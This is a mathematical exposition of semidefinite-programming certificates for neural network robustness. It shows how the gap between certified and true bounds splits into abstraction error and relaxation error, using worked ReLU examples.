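# Abstraction error and relaxation error in quadratic-constraint certificates for neural networks

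## What does a quadratic-constraint certificate compute?

A quadratic-constraint certificate is a proof that a chosen output of a neural network stays below a stated bound for every input in a given set. A computer finds the proof by numerical optimisation. The bound is often higher than the largest output the network reaches on that set, for two possible reasons. First, to make the problem tractable, the method replaces each nonlinear function in the network with quadratic inequalities that the function satisfies, and points that the network never produces may satisfy them too. Second, the method searches only for proofs of one particular algebraic form, and the best bound that the inequalities imply may have no proof of that form.

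The demand for such proofs comes largely from adversarial examples, which are small, deliberately chosen changes to an input that make a classifier pick the wrong class. A search for such changes can show that a network is fragile, but a failed search does not prove that it is robust. Exact methods such as mixed-integer programming can settle the question for piecewise linear networks, but their running time grows exponentially with network size in the worst case. Certificates from convex optimisation are faster but inexact. The main tool in quadratic certificates is the S-procedure, which comes from control theory. Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, trace the idea back to work by Lur'e and Postnikov in the 1940s.

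### The verification problem

A feedforward network with $\ell$ hidden layers turns an input vector $x$ into an output $f(x)$ by the recursion

$$x^0 = x,\qquad x^{k+1} = \phi(W^k x^k + b^k)\ \ (k = 0,\dots,\ell-1),\qquad f(x) = W^\ell x^\ell + b^\ell .$$

Training has already fixed the weight matrices $W^k$ and bias vectors $b^k$. The map $\phi$ applies the same scalar activation function $\varphi$ to every coordinate, and each coordinate is a neuron. Common activation functions are ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, and the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(z)$, where $z$ is the neuron's pre-activation.

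The verification problem is to

$$\text{maximise } c^\top f(x) \quad\text{subject to } x \in \mathcal X ,$$

where the vector $c$ selects the quantity of interest and $\mathcal X$ is the input set. Its optimum is the true value. For a classifier that gives each class a score, $c$ has a 1 at some wrong class and a −1 at the right one. A negative true value then means that no input in $\mathcal X$ lifts the wrong class above the right one, and one repeats the calculation for each wrong class. The input set is usually a box, which lets every coordinate move by at most $\epsilon$ from a reference input, or an ellipsoid.

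Since $\phi$ is nonlinear, the problem is not convex. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) calls it intractable in general and computes an upper bound instead. A negative upper bound is enough to prove safety, because the true value must then also be negative. If the bound is positive, the true value could still have either sign.

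### Quadratic constraints for sets and functions

The formulation that most later work builds on is DeepSDP, which Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, introduced. In their definition, a set $\mathcal X$ satisfies the quadratic constraint of a symmetric matrix $P$ if

$$s^\top P\,s \ge 0 \quad\text{for every column vector } s=(x,1) \text{ with } x\in\mathcal X .$$

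The 1 at the end of the vector lets a single matrix represent quadratic, linear and constant terms. Robust control formulations usually omit it, but Fazlyab and colleagues include it so that simple upper and lower bounds fit the same format.

A box can be written this way because $l_i\le x_i\le u_i$ holds exactly when $(x_i-l_i)(u_i-x_i)\ge 0$. Any sum of these inequalities with nonnegative weights $\gamma_i$ is also valid, so the box yields a family of matrices $P$, with one weight per coordinate. The ellipsoid $\|Ax+b\|_2\le 1$ needs only the inequality $1-\|Ax+b\|_2^2\ge 0$ and a single weight. These weights are the multipliers, and the optimisation searches for the values that give the best bound.

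For an activation function the definition is the same, applied to the function's graph: $\phi$ satisfies the quadratic constraint of $Q$ if

$$r^\top Q\,r \ge 0 \quad\text{for every column vector } r=(z,\phi(z),1), \text{ whatever the value of } z .$$

The oldest example is the sector constraint. A scalar function lies in the sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ if

$$(\varphi(z)-\alpha z)(\varphi(z)-\beta z)\le 0 \quad\text{for all } z.$$

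The factors $y-\alpha z$ and $y-\beta z$ can never have the same sign, so the graph stays between the lines $y=\alpha z$ and $y=\beta z$. Both ReLU and tanh lie in the sector $[0,1]$. The graph of tanh passes through the sector's interior, while the graph of ReLU lies on its edges, which is why a few quadratic constraints can describe ReLU exactly.

A sector says nothing about steepness, and a function may zigzag violently between the two lines. Slope restriction rules this out. It requires every chord of the graph to have a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

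$$\alpha \le \frac{\varphi(z)-\varphi(z^*)}{z-z^*}\le \beta \quad\text{for all } z\ne z^* .$$

ReLU, tanh and the logistic sigmoid meet this condition with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. If $\varphi(0)=0$, setting $z^*=0$ gives the sector condition. The sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so it satisfies the slope restriction but no sector condition.

Because slope restriction involves two points of a graph, it can link two neurons. Neurons $i$ and $j$ apply the same $\varphi$, so the pairs $(z_i,y_i)$ and $(z_j,y_j)$ of pre-activation and output lie on one graph, and the chord between them obeys

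$$\big(y_i-y_j-\alpha(z_i-z_j)\big)\big(y_i-y_j-\beta(z_i-z_j)\big)\le 0 .$$

Fazlyab and colleagues use these inequalities, which they call repeated nonlinearities. The two neurons can be in different layers, so a network with $n$ neurons has $n(n-1)/2$ such pairs.

For a single neuron with pre-activation $z$ and output $y$ the matrices are small enough to write out. Multiplying out the sector inequality and reversing its sign gives

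$$-2(y-\alpha z)(y-\beta z)=\begin{bmatrix} z\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} -2\alpha\beta & \alpha+\beta & 0\\ \alpha+\beta & -2 & 0\\ 0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} z\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix}\ge 0 .$$

For ReLU one can say more, since it satisfies $y(z-y)=0$, $y\ge z$ and $y\ge 0$. Give these three conditions the multipliers $\lambda$, $\nu$ and $\eta$ and add them up, with a factor of 2 for convenience. The result is

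$$\begin{bmatrix} z\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} 0 & \lambda & -\nu\\ \lambda & -2\lambda & \nu+\eta\\ -\nu & \nu+\eta & 0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} z\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix} = 2\lambda\,y(z-y)+2\nu(y-z)+2\eta\,y\ \ge 0 .$$

Here $\nu$ and $\eta$ must be nonnegative, while $\lambda$ may have either sign, because the term it multiplies is zero on the graph.

These constraints only have to hold for the pre-activations that can occur for inputs in $\mathcal X$, and interval arithmetic can bound those with little computation. It carries a lower and an upper bound forward layer by layer, swapping the two wherever a weight is negative. If the bounds show that a ReLU neuron's pre-activation never goes below zero, then $y=z$ for every input in $\mathcal X$, and $\nu$ may take either sign as well.

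### The DeepSDP matrix inequality

For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x)=W^1y+b^1$ with $y=\phi(W^0x+b^0)$, DeepSDP expresses everything it uses as a quadratic form in the vector $v=(x,y,1)$.

The input constraint becomes $v^\top M_{\rm in}(P)\,v\ge 0$ for all $x\in\mathcal X$, where $M_{\rm in}(P)$ is $P$ padded with zero rows and columns for the entries of $y$.

The activation constraint concerns $(z,y,1)$ and not $v$, but the pre-activation $z=W^0x+b^0$ is a linear function of $v$. Hence

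$$M_{\rm mid}(Q)=T^\top Q\,T,\qquad T=\begin{bmatrix} W^0&0&b^0\\ 0&I&0\\ 0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Tv=\begin{bmatrix} z\\ y\\ 1\end{bmatrix},$$

and $v^\top M_{\rm mid}(Q)\,v\ge 0$ whenever $y=\phi(W^0x+b^0)$.

The output term contains the bound $d$ that one hopes to prove:

$$M_{\rm out}(d)=\begin{bmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 0&0&W^{1\top}c\\ 0&c^\top W^1&2c^\top b^1-2d\end{bmatrix},\qquad v^\top M_{\rm out}(d)\,v = 2\big(c^\top f(x)-d\big).$$

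Now require the sum of the three matrices to be negative semidefinite, meaning that it has no positive eigenvalue:

$$M_{\rm in}(P)+M_{\rm mid}(Q)+M_{\rm out}(d)\preceq 0 .$$

Multiplying the matrix inequality by $v^\top$ on the left and $v$ on the right, where $v$ comes from a real run of the network on some $x\in\mathcal X$, gives a sum of input, activation and output terms that is at most zero. The input and activation terms are at least zero, so the output term must be at most zero, which means that $c^\top f(x)\le d$. This holds for every $x\in\mathcal X$, so $d$ is an upper bound on the true value.

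The multipliers inside $P$ and $Q$ and the number $d$ all enter the matrices linearly, so minimising $d$ under the matrix inequality is a semidefinite program (SDP). SDPs are convex, and Stanford's *Linear matrix inequalities and the S-procedure* (2009) states that solvers either find a global optimum or establish that no solution exists. The smallest $d$ is the certified value.

One neuron shows what the solver looks for. Let $f(x)=\max(0,x)$ with $-1\le x\le 1$, so that the true value is 1. Choose $\gamma=\tfrac12$ for the input, $\lambda=1$ and $\nu=\eta=0$ for the activation function, and $d=1$. The three matrices add up to

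$$\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&1&0\\1&-2&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&-2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&1&0\\1&-2&1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix},$$

and the quadratic form of the last matrix is $-(x-y)^2-(y-1)^2$, which is never positive. Rearranged, the certificate is an identity that anyone can check by expanding it:

$$2(1-y) = (1-x^2)+2y(x-y)+(x-y)^2+(y-1)^2 .$$

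The first term on the right is nonnegative on the input set, the second is nonnegative in the sector $[0,1]$, and the other two are squares, so $y\le 1$. The only property of ReLU that the proof uses is $y(x-y)\ge 0$. Tanh also satisfies this inequality, so the same identity bounds tanh by 1 on this interval, where its maximum is about 0.76.

The same argument works for deeper networks. The stacked vector becomes $v=(x^0,x^1,\dots,x^\ell,1)$. With $\mathbf x=(x^0,\dots,x^\ell)$, the whole network can be written as $\mathbf B\mathbf x=\phi(\mathbf A\mathbf x+\mathbf b)$, where $\mathbf A$ and $\mathbf b$ produce all the pre-activations at once and $\mathbf B$ selects all the neurons' outputs. The matrix $T$ changes accordingly, and the proof is otherwise the same. The matrix inequality has one row for each input coordinate and each neuron, plus one, and the number of multipliers for the pairwise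 slope constraints grows with the square of the number of neurons.

The S-procedure turns many quadratic inequalities into one matrix inequality. In the general form given in *A fresh geometrical look at the general S-procedure* (De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty, 2021), one proves that $q_0\ge 0$ wherever $q_1,\dots,q_p\ge 0$ by finding multipliers $\alpha_i\ge 0$ for which $q_0-\sum_i\alpha_iq_i$ is nonnegative everywhere. Yakubovich proved in 1971 that if there is only one constraint and some point satisfies it strictly, such a multiplier exists whenever the implication holds. With several constraints, the implication can hold even when no such multipliers exist. For example, Pólik and Terlaky point out that $u^2\ge1$, $v^2\ge1$, $u\ge0$ and $v\ge0$ together imply $uv\ge1$, but no weighted sum of the four proves it.

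### Lifting to a moment matrix

Raghunathan and colleagues had derived a bound of this type a year earlier. They enlarge the set over which the maximisation runs until the problem becomes convex, rather than searching for a proof.

They start from a quadratic program. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a box as input set, it maximises $c^\top(W^1y+b^1)$ over all $x$ and $y$ that satisfy

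$$y_i\ge0,\qquad y_i\ge z_i,\qquad y_i^2=y_iz_i,\qquad x_j^2\le(l_j+u_j)x_j-l_ju_j ,$$

with $z=W^0x+b^0$ as before. The same construction works for any activation function and any choice of quadratic constraints. The points $v$ that satisfy the chosen constraints, whether or not the network can produce them, form the abstracted set.

Next comes the lifting. Collect all products of two entries of $v$ in a matrix, the moment matrix:

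$$G=vv^\top=\begin{bmatrix} xx^\top&xy^\top&x\\ yx^\top&yy^\top&y\\ x^\top&y^\top&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

$G[y_iz_i]$ denotes the entry, or combination of entries, that stands for the product $y_iz_i$. Each constraint on $v$ is then linear in $G$. For instance, $y_i^2=y_iz_i$ becomes $G[y_i^2]=G[y_iz_i]$, and in general $v^\top Mv\ge0$ becomes $\operatorname{tr}(MG)\ge0$, where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. A matrix $G$ has the form $vv^\top$, with last entry of $v$ equal to 1, exactly when it is positive semidefinite, its bottom right entry is 1, and its rank is one. Only the rank condition is not convex. Raghunathan and colleagues drop it, which leaves an SDP. The SDP's feasible set contains every $vv^\top$ from the abstracted set and usually other matrices too, so its maximum is an upper bound. If the solver returns a rank-one matrix, that matrix comes from a single point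 of the abstracted set.

Every positive semidefinite $G$ with 1 in the corner is the average of $vv^\top$ over some random vector $v$ (hence "moment"), but the constraints need to hold only on average. For example, take the single ReLU neuron on $[-1,1]$ and average the two runs $x=1$, $y=1$ and $x=-1$, $y=0$. The resulting $G$ has $G[x]=0$ and $G[y]=\tfrac12$, even though the neuron maps 0 to 0. This doesn't loosen the bound, because the objective is linear in $G$, so an average of real runs cannot give a better objective value than the best of them. The bound can be loosened by matrices that satisfy the constraints on average but are not averages of points that each satisfy them.

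Raghunathan and colleagues describe this geometrically. A positive semidefinite $G$ is a matrix of inner products, so each scalar variable becomes a vector $\vec x$ or $\vec y$, and the constant 1 becomes a unit vector $\vec e$. The value of a variable is its vector's projection on $\vec e$, and its square becomes the vector's squared length. For one ReLU neuron with pre-activation $x$, the equation $y^2=xy$ means that $\vec y$ is perpendicular to $\vec y-\vec x$, so $\vec y$ lies on a sphere that has $\vec x$ as a diameter. The largest possible projection of $\vec y$ on $\vec e$ is therefore $\tfrac12(\|\vec x\|+\vec x\cdot\vec e)$. If $\vec x$ is parallel to $\vec e$, this is the correct output, $\max(0,x)$. If $\vec x$ keeps the same projection but tilts away from $\vec e$, it gets longer and the largest permitted output rises. To limit this length, they add bounds such as $x_j^2\le(l_j+u_j)x_j-l_ju_j$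 at the hidden layers as well as at the input.

### Two forms of one problem

The two SDPs are duals of each other when they use the same constraints. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that DeepSDP is the dual of the lifted quadratic program and that its multipliers are the dual variables of the lifted constraints. The SDPs in the 2018 and 2019 papers do not quite match, because DeepSDP can include the slope constraints between pairs of neurons and the earlier program does not.

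Half of the relation follows from the DeepSDP proof itself. Replace $vv^\top$ in that proof by any feasible moment matrix $G$. The trace of the product of a negative semidefinite and a positive semidefinite matrix is at most zero, so

$$0\ \ge\ \operatorname{tr}\big((M_{\rm in}+M_{\rm mid}+M_{\rm out})\,G\big)\ \ge\ 2\,(\text{objective at }G-d),$$

since the input and activation terms contribute nonnegative amounts. Every $d$ that DeepSDP certifies thus bounds the objective at every feasible moment matrix, including those that correspond to no point at all. DeepSDP can never return a smaller number than the lifted program. In the one-neuron example both return 1: the all-ones matrix, from $x=y=1$, is feasible and attains the bound that the identity proves.

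*Strong duality in Lasserre's hierarchy for polynomial optimization* (Josz and Henrion, 2014) collects the standard conditions under which the two values are equal. They agree if either SDP has a strictly feasible point, or if the set of optimal moment matrices is nonempty and bounded. The second condition holds for ReLU networks on a box. The quadratic input constraints bound each $G[x_j^2]$. At a neuron, $G[y^2]=G[yz]$, and positive semidefiniteness gives $G[yz]^2\le G[y^2]\,G[z^2]$, so $G[y^2]\le G[z^2]$. Bounds on one layer therefore give bounds on the next, and all entries of $G$ stay bounded. The feasible set is nonempty because any actual run of the network gives a feasible point. A similar argument covers any activation function in a finite sector. In these cases, the certified value is the same whichever of the two programs the solver works on.

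However, how the constraints are written does matter. Josz and Henrion cite a small problem due to Schweighofer: minimise $x_1x_2$ subject to $-1\le x_1\le1$ and $x_2^2\le0$. The lifted program gives the correct answer, zero, but its dual proves no lower bound because the bounds on $x_1$ are linear and so supply no $x_1^2$ term to balance the product $x_1x_2$. If the bounds are instead written as $(1-x_1)(1+x_1)\ge0$, the form that DeepSDP uses for a box, the dual can prove lower bounds arbitrarily close to zero.

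## How is the gap divided into two errors?

If the certified value is 5 and the true value is 1, the bound is loose. Finding which step of the method made it loose requires a third number, the abstracted value, which is the best bound that any proof could derive from the chosen constraints.

### Three values in order

Let $\mathcal A$ be the abstracted set of vectors $v=(x^0,\dots,x^\ell,1)$. The three values are

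$$p_{\rm true}=\max_{x\in\mathcal X}c^\top f(x),\qquad p_{\rm abs}=\max_{v\in\mathcal A}c^\top(W^\ell x^\ell+b^\ell),\qquad p_{\rm cert}=\text{the smallest } d \text{ that DeepSDP certifies}.$$

DeepSDP uses weighted sums of constraints, but this does not change $\mathcal A$, because a point satisfies all the permitted sums exactly when it satisfies each constraint separately (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022, *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*).

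The values always come in the same order:

$$p_{\rm true}\ \le\ p_{\rm abs}\ \le\ p_{\rm cert}.$$

The left inequality holds because every real run of the network satisfies the constraints, so it belongs to $\mathcal A$. The right one holds because the soundness proof for DeepSDP assumes only that the vector $v$ satisfies the constraints, so it covers all of $\mathcal A$, including points that no input can produce. *The Yakubovich S-Lemma Revisited* (Proskurnikov, Davydov and Bullo, 2022) presents the same fact as weak duality, meaning that the optimum of a constrained quadratic maximisation never exceeds that of the dual problem over multipliers.

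The total gap therefore splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

$$p_{\rm cert}-p_{\rm true}=\underbrace{(p_{\rm abs}-p_{\rm true})}_{\text{abstraction error}}+\underbrace{(p_{\rm cert}-p_{\rm abs})}_{\text{relaxation error}} .$$

Control theorists call the S-procedure lossless when it can prove everything that the constraints imply. In that case the relaxation error is zero.

The abstracted value depends only on the constraints, so using a stronger method of proof doesn't change it. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, compare several convex programs for one exact quadratic formulation of a ReLU network. The ordinary SDP gives the weakest bound. A stricter SDP, which also requires the entries of a suitably arranged moment matrix to be nonnegative, gives a bound at least as good. A third program has no relaxation error but is intractable.

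The word "abstraction" comes from Fazlyab and colleagues. In the DeepSDP paper, they remove the activation functions from the network, keep only the constraints that link pre-activations to outputs, and verify this abstracted network in place of the original. A companion paper by Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, states that for any ellipsoid of inputs, the outputs of the abstracted network must include all those of the original. The abstracted network may permit many outputs for one input, so it is not a function.

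*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses "abstraction" differently. Its abstract network is an ordinary but smaller network, made by merging neurons so that the output is never below the original's. Both kinds of abstraction can produce spurious counterexamples, violations that the real network cannot reproduce.

Papers also differ in how they use "relaxation". Brown and colleagues write that the accuracy of an SDP formulation reflects both how faithfully it represents the network's computation and how it relaxes intractable constraints, which is the same division into two errors. But they use "relaxation gap" for the whole difference between the exact optimum and the relaxed one. This difference in usage rarely matters for ReLU, because a few quadratic constraints describe the function exactly. When the constraints describe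 an activation function only loosely, the "relaxation gap" contains both errors.

### Example A: a loose description

A single neuron is enough to show both errors. Let $y=\max(0,x)$ with $-1\le x\le 2$. We write the interval as $(x+1)(2-x)\ge0$, describe ReLU only by the sector constraint $y(y-x)\le0$, and maximise $\tfrac23x-2y$.

On the real neuron, this quantity equals $-\tfrac43x$ for $x\ge0$ and $\tfrac23x$ for $x<0$. It is never positive and equals 0 at $x=0$, so the true value is 0.

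The sector constraint permits every $y$ between 0 and $x$. For positive $x$, the best choice is $y=0$, which gives $\tfrac23x$ and has a maximum of $\tfrac43$ at $(2,0)$. For negative $x$, the best choice is $y=x$, which gives $-\tfrac43x$ and has a maximum of $\tfrac43$ at $(-1,-1)$. The abstracted value is therefore $\tfrac43$. ReLU produces neither point, since it maps 2 to 2 and −1 to 0.

For the certified value, one looks for the smallest $d$ for which some multipliers $\lambda\ge0$ (sector) and $\gamma\ge0$ (interval) make

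$$d-\big(\tfrac23x-2y\big)-\lambda\,y(x-y)-\gamma\,(x+1)(2-x)$$

nonnegative for all real $x$ and $y$. Multiplied out, the expression is

$$\gamma x^2-\lambda xy+\lambda y^2-\big(\tfrac23+\gamma\big)x+2y+d-2\gamma .$$

Choose $\lambda=\tfrac43$ and $\gamma=\tfrac13$. The quadratic terms then combine to $\tfrac13(x-2y)^2$ and the linear terms to $-(x-2y)$, so everything depends on the single combination $u=x-2y$:

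$$\tfrac13u^2-u+d-\tfrac23=\tfrac13\big(u-\tfrac32\big)^2+d-\tfrac{17}{12}.$$

This is nonnegative for every $u$ once $d$ reaches $\tfrac{17}{12}$, and at that value only the perfect square remains. The certificate is the identity

$$\tfrac{17}{12}-\big(\tfrac23x-2y\big)=\tfrac43\,y(x-y)+\tfrac13\,(x+1)(2-x)+\tfrac13\big(x-2y-\tfrac32\big)^2 .$$

No other multipliers give a smaller bound. This can be shown by averaging the moment matrices of the points $(\tfrac32,0)$, with weight $\tfrac7{12}$, and $(-\tfrac32,-\tfrac32)$, with weight $\tfrac5{12}$. Both points satisfy the sector constraint with equality. The expression $(x+1)(2-x)$ equals $\tfrac54$ at the first point and $-\tfrac74$ at the second, where $x=-\tfrac32$ is outside the interval, and its weighted average is zero. The averaged matrix is therefore feasible. The objective is 1 at the first point and 2 at the second, so its weighted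 average is $\tfrac{17}{12}$. Every certified $d$ bounds the objective at every feasible moment matrix, so no certified $d$ can be below $\tfrac{17}{12}$.

The abstraction error in example A is $\tfrac43$ and the relaxation error is $\tfrac1{12}$.

The relaxation error can be nonzero only with at least two constraints, because the S-procedure is lossless for a single constraint that some point satisfies strictly. *Optimal Recovery from Inaccurate Data in Hilbert Spaces* (2021) gives a case with two constraints, in three or more variables, where the S-procedure is still lossless because the quadratic functions have no linear terms. Linear terms also matter in example A, where the interval constraint has one because the interval is not centred at zero. On $[-1,1]$ the constraint is $1-x^2\ge0$, and the abstracted and certified values of the same objective are both $\tfrac43$, with multipliers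 2 for the sector and $\tfrac23$ for the interval. This change removes the relaxation error and leaves the abstraction error the same.

### Example B: an exact description

For the same neuron and interval $[-1,2]$, we now describe ReLU exactly, by $y\ge0$, $y\ge x$ and $y(y-x)=0$, and maximise $2y-\tfrac43x$. On the graph of ReLU, this objective equals $\tfrac23x$ for $x\ge0$ and $-\tfrac43x$ for $x<0$, so it reaches its maximum of $\tfrac43$ at both ends of the interval. The abstracted set is exactly the set of real runs, so the true and abstracted values are both $\tfrac43$.

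The certified value is still $\tfrac{17}{12}$. Replacing $y$ by $x-y$ turns the objective of example A into this one and leaves the product $y(x-y)$ unchanged, so the old certificate becomes

$$\tfrac{17}{12}-\big(2y-\tfrac43x\big)=\tfrac43\,y(x-y)+\tfrac13\,(x+1)(2-x)+\tfrac13\big(2y-x-\tfrac32\big)^2 .$$

The same substitution sends the two averaged points to $(\tfrac32,\tfrac32)$ and $(-\tfrac32,0)$. Both lie on the graph of ReLU, so they satisfy all three activation constraints. The only violation is that $-\tfrac32$ lies outside the interval. Their weighted average is $x=\tfrac14$, $y=\tfrac78$, where the objective is $\tfrac{17}{12}$. An exact description of the activation function therefore does not rule out this solution, and the whole gap of $\tfrac1{12}$ is relaxation error.

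One more inequality removes it. The chord that joins the ends of the graph, from $(-1,0)$ to $(2,2)$, is the line $y=\tfrac23(x+1)$, and ReLU never rises above it on the interval. The constraint $y\le\tfrac23(x+1)$ is thus redundant and leaves the abstracted set as it was. But the SDP's solution violates it, since at $x=\tfrac14$ the chord has height $\tfrac56$, just below $\tfrac78$. With the chord included, a multiplier of 2 proves the exact bound:

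$$\tfrac43-\big(2y-\tfrac43x\big)=2\Big(\tfrac23(x+1)-y\Big).$$

A redundant inequality of this kind does much less for example A. The mirror image of the chord under the same substitution is $y\ge\tfrac13(x-2)$, which holds at every point of that example's abstracted set. Adding it lowers the certified value from $\tfrac{17}{12}$ to $\tfrac43$, which is as far as it can go. Adding $y\ge0$ and $y\ge x$ instead lowers it all the way to 0, because

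$$0-\big(\tfrac23x-2y\big)=\tfrac23(y-x)+\tfrac43y .$$

In example A, these two inequalities exclude $(2,0)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the two points at which the abstracted value was too high, so they are not redundant.

### What the errors mean for a safety threshold

A safety requirement usually sets a threshold $t$ that the output quantity must not exceed. The verifier can then fix $d=t$ and check only whether suitable multipliers exist. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) does this for linear safety constraints. If no suitable multipliers exist, the result does not tell the user what to change. If the network is in fact safe, so that $p_{\rm true}\le t$, the change that will help depends on whether the threshold lies above or below the abstracted value.

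If $p_{\rm true}\le t<p_{\rm abs}$, no proof from the chosen constraints exists. In example A, take $t=1$. The real neuron never exceeds 0, but the point $(2,0)$ satisfies every constraint in the description and gives $\tfrac43$. A valid proof from those constraints would have to hold at $(2,0)$, where the conclusion is false. Proving the bound therefore requires a better description, because neither a larger SDP nor an exact search over the abstracted set can rule out $(2,0)$.

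If $p_{\rm abs}\le t<p_{\rm cert}$, the constraints imply the bound $t$, but the SDP cannot certify it. This happens in example A with $t=1.4$, because $p_{\rm abs}=\tfrac43\approx1.333$ and $p_{\rm cert}=\tfrac{17}{12}\approx1.417$. Adding the inequality $y\ge\tfrac13(x-2)$ lets the SDP certify the bound. This inequality already follows from the sector and interval constraints, so no more facts about ReLU are needed.

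*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) documents the first of these situations on a large scale, for verifiers based on linear programming. These verifiers replace each activation function by a convex region around its graph. For ReLU the best such region is a triangle, whose top side is the chord. Fast verifiers of this type solve the resulting linear program only approximately. Solving it exactly barely improved the bounds in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years, on networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. The smallest adversarial change that an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change that the verifier could certify as harmless. Exact solutions also did not significantly close the gap to the exact robust error in the cases where mixed-integer programming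 could compute that error.

In the terms used for quadratic certificates, the remaining gap was abstraction error. As De Lara and Hiriart-Urruty note, the S-procedure is lossless when all the functions are linear, so an exactly solved linear program has no relaxation error. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) then reduced the abstraction error by introducing tighter inequalities for single neurons, and a fast algorithm based on them surpassed the strongest possible algorithm that uses only the triangle.

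### Both errors depend on the property

Even for a given network, each error depends on the objective, the quantity being maximised, so the same description can be tight for one objective and loose for another. The table varies only the objective in example A and keeps everything else fixed, including the sector constraint as the only description of ReLU.

| Objective | True value | Abstracted value | Certified value | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
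|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ | $2$ | $2$ | $2$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $-y$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ | $1$ | $0$ |
| $\tfrac23x-2y$ | $0$ | $\tfrac43$ | $\tfrac{17}{12}$ | $\tfrac43$ | $\tfrac1{12}$ |
| $2y-\tfrac43x$ | $\tfrac43$ | $\tfrac43$ | $\tfrac{17}{12}$ | $0$ | $\tfrac1{12}$ |

The sector constraint gives the same upper bound on $y$ as an exact description would. The largest permitted $y$ occurs at $(2,2)$, which is a real run, and multipliers of $\tfrac12$ for the sector and $\tfrac13$ for the interval prove the bound of 2. For a lower bound on $y$, which means maximising $-y$, the extreme point is $(-1,-1)$, and the bound is off by 1. The objective of example B, in the last row, has no abstraction error even under the loose description, because its maximum over the abstracted set occurs at $(-1,0)$ and $(2,2)$, both on the graph of ReLU. The certificate in example B used only the sector and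 the interval.

For a classifier with ten classes, there are nine such problems per image, and the split between the two errors can differ among them. Doubling the objective $c$ doubles both errors, so their absolute sizes are comparable only between objectives on the same scale.

### Loose descriptions of the input set

The input constraints also help define the abstracted set. If they admit inputs outside $\mathcal X$, they can cause abstraction error by making the abstracted value too high, even when the activation functions have exact descriptions.

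Boxes cause no such error, because one quadratic inequality per coordinate describes them exactly. However, replacing the $n$ inequalities $1-x_j^2\ge0$ of the box $[-1,1]^n$ with their sum enlarges the box to a ball of radius $\sqrt n$ whose surface passes through the box's corners. With 100 inputs, this raises the largest value of $x_1$ from 1 to 10. The largest value of $x_1+\dots+x_{100}$ stays at 100, because both sets reach it at the same corner. Forcing all the coordinates to share one multiplier has the same effect as using the ball. When the specification itself is a ball, as in *SDP-CROWN* (2025), the single inequality is exact.

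Polytopes, which are sets given by linear inequalities $H_i^\top x\le h_i$, need more care. DeepSDP describes them by the products

$$(H_i^\top x-h_i)(H_j^\top x-h_j)\ge0\qquad(i\ne j),$$

which hold on the polytope because both factors are nonpositive there. They also hold wherever both factors are positive. For the wedge $x_1\le0$, $x_2\le0$ the only product is $x_1x_2\ge0$, and the whole opposite quadrant satisfies it. Fazlyab and colleagues give a condition for exactness: no point may violate all the linear inequalities at once. The wedge fails this test. A nonempty bounded polytope always passes it. If some point $x$ violated every inequality and $x'$ satisfied them all, one could start at $x'$ and move directly away from $x$ for ever without leaving the polytope, so the polytope would be unbounded.

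A polytope with $m$ inequalities has $m(m-1)/2$ products, and it is tempting to drop some of them. Fazlyab and colleagues suggest keeping those whose two boundaries meet inside the polytope. For the triangle $x_1\ge0$, $x_2\ge0$, $x_1+x_2\le1$, this rule keeps all three products, since each pair of sides meets at a corner. Without the product of the first two inequalities, the remaining constraints are

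$$-x_1(x_1+x_2-1)\ge0,\qquad -x_2(x_1+x_2-1)\ge0 .$$

Every point on the line $x_1+x_2=1$ satisfies both, however far from the triangle, so $x_1$ has no upper limit on the abstracted set. Its largest value on the triangle is 1.

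## Why is all the error relaxation error in a ReLU network?

If a certificate for a ReLU network uses all three ReLU conditions at every neuron and describes the input set exactly, the abstraction error is zero for every objective. The whole gap between the certified value and the true value is then relaxation error.

### Why the description is exact

The three conditions on a neuron with pre-activation $z$ and output $y$ are

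$$y(y-z)=0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\ge0 .$$

Raghunathan and colleagues give a short proof. The equation implies that $y$ is either 0 or $z$, and the inequalities imply that $y$ is at least as large as both, so $y = \max(0,z)$.

The sector inequality $y(y-z)\le0$ can replace the equation. Since $y$ and $y-z$ are both nonnegative, their product cannot be negative, so the inequality forces it to be zero. The replacement therefore leaves the abstracted set unchanged, although the SDP may return a looser bound. Azuma and colleagues use the inequality for their single-neuron network.

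For the whole network, take any point $(x^0,\dots,x^\ell,1)$ of the abstracted set. The input constraints are exact, so $x^0$ belongs to $\mathcal X$. The first layer's pre-activations are $W^0x^0+b^0$, with no approximation, and the three conditions then leave only one possible value for each neuron in $x^1$. The same argument fixes $x^2$ from $x^1$, and so on up to $x^\ell$. The point is therefore the network's actual run on $x^0$. The abstracted set contains the real runs and nothing else, so

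$$p_{\rm abs}=p_{\rm true}.$$

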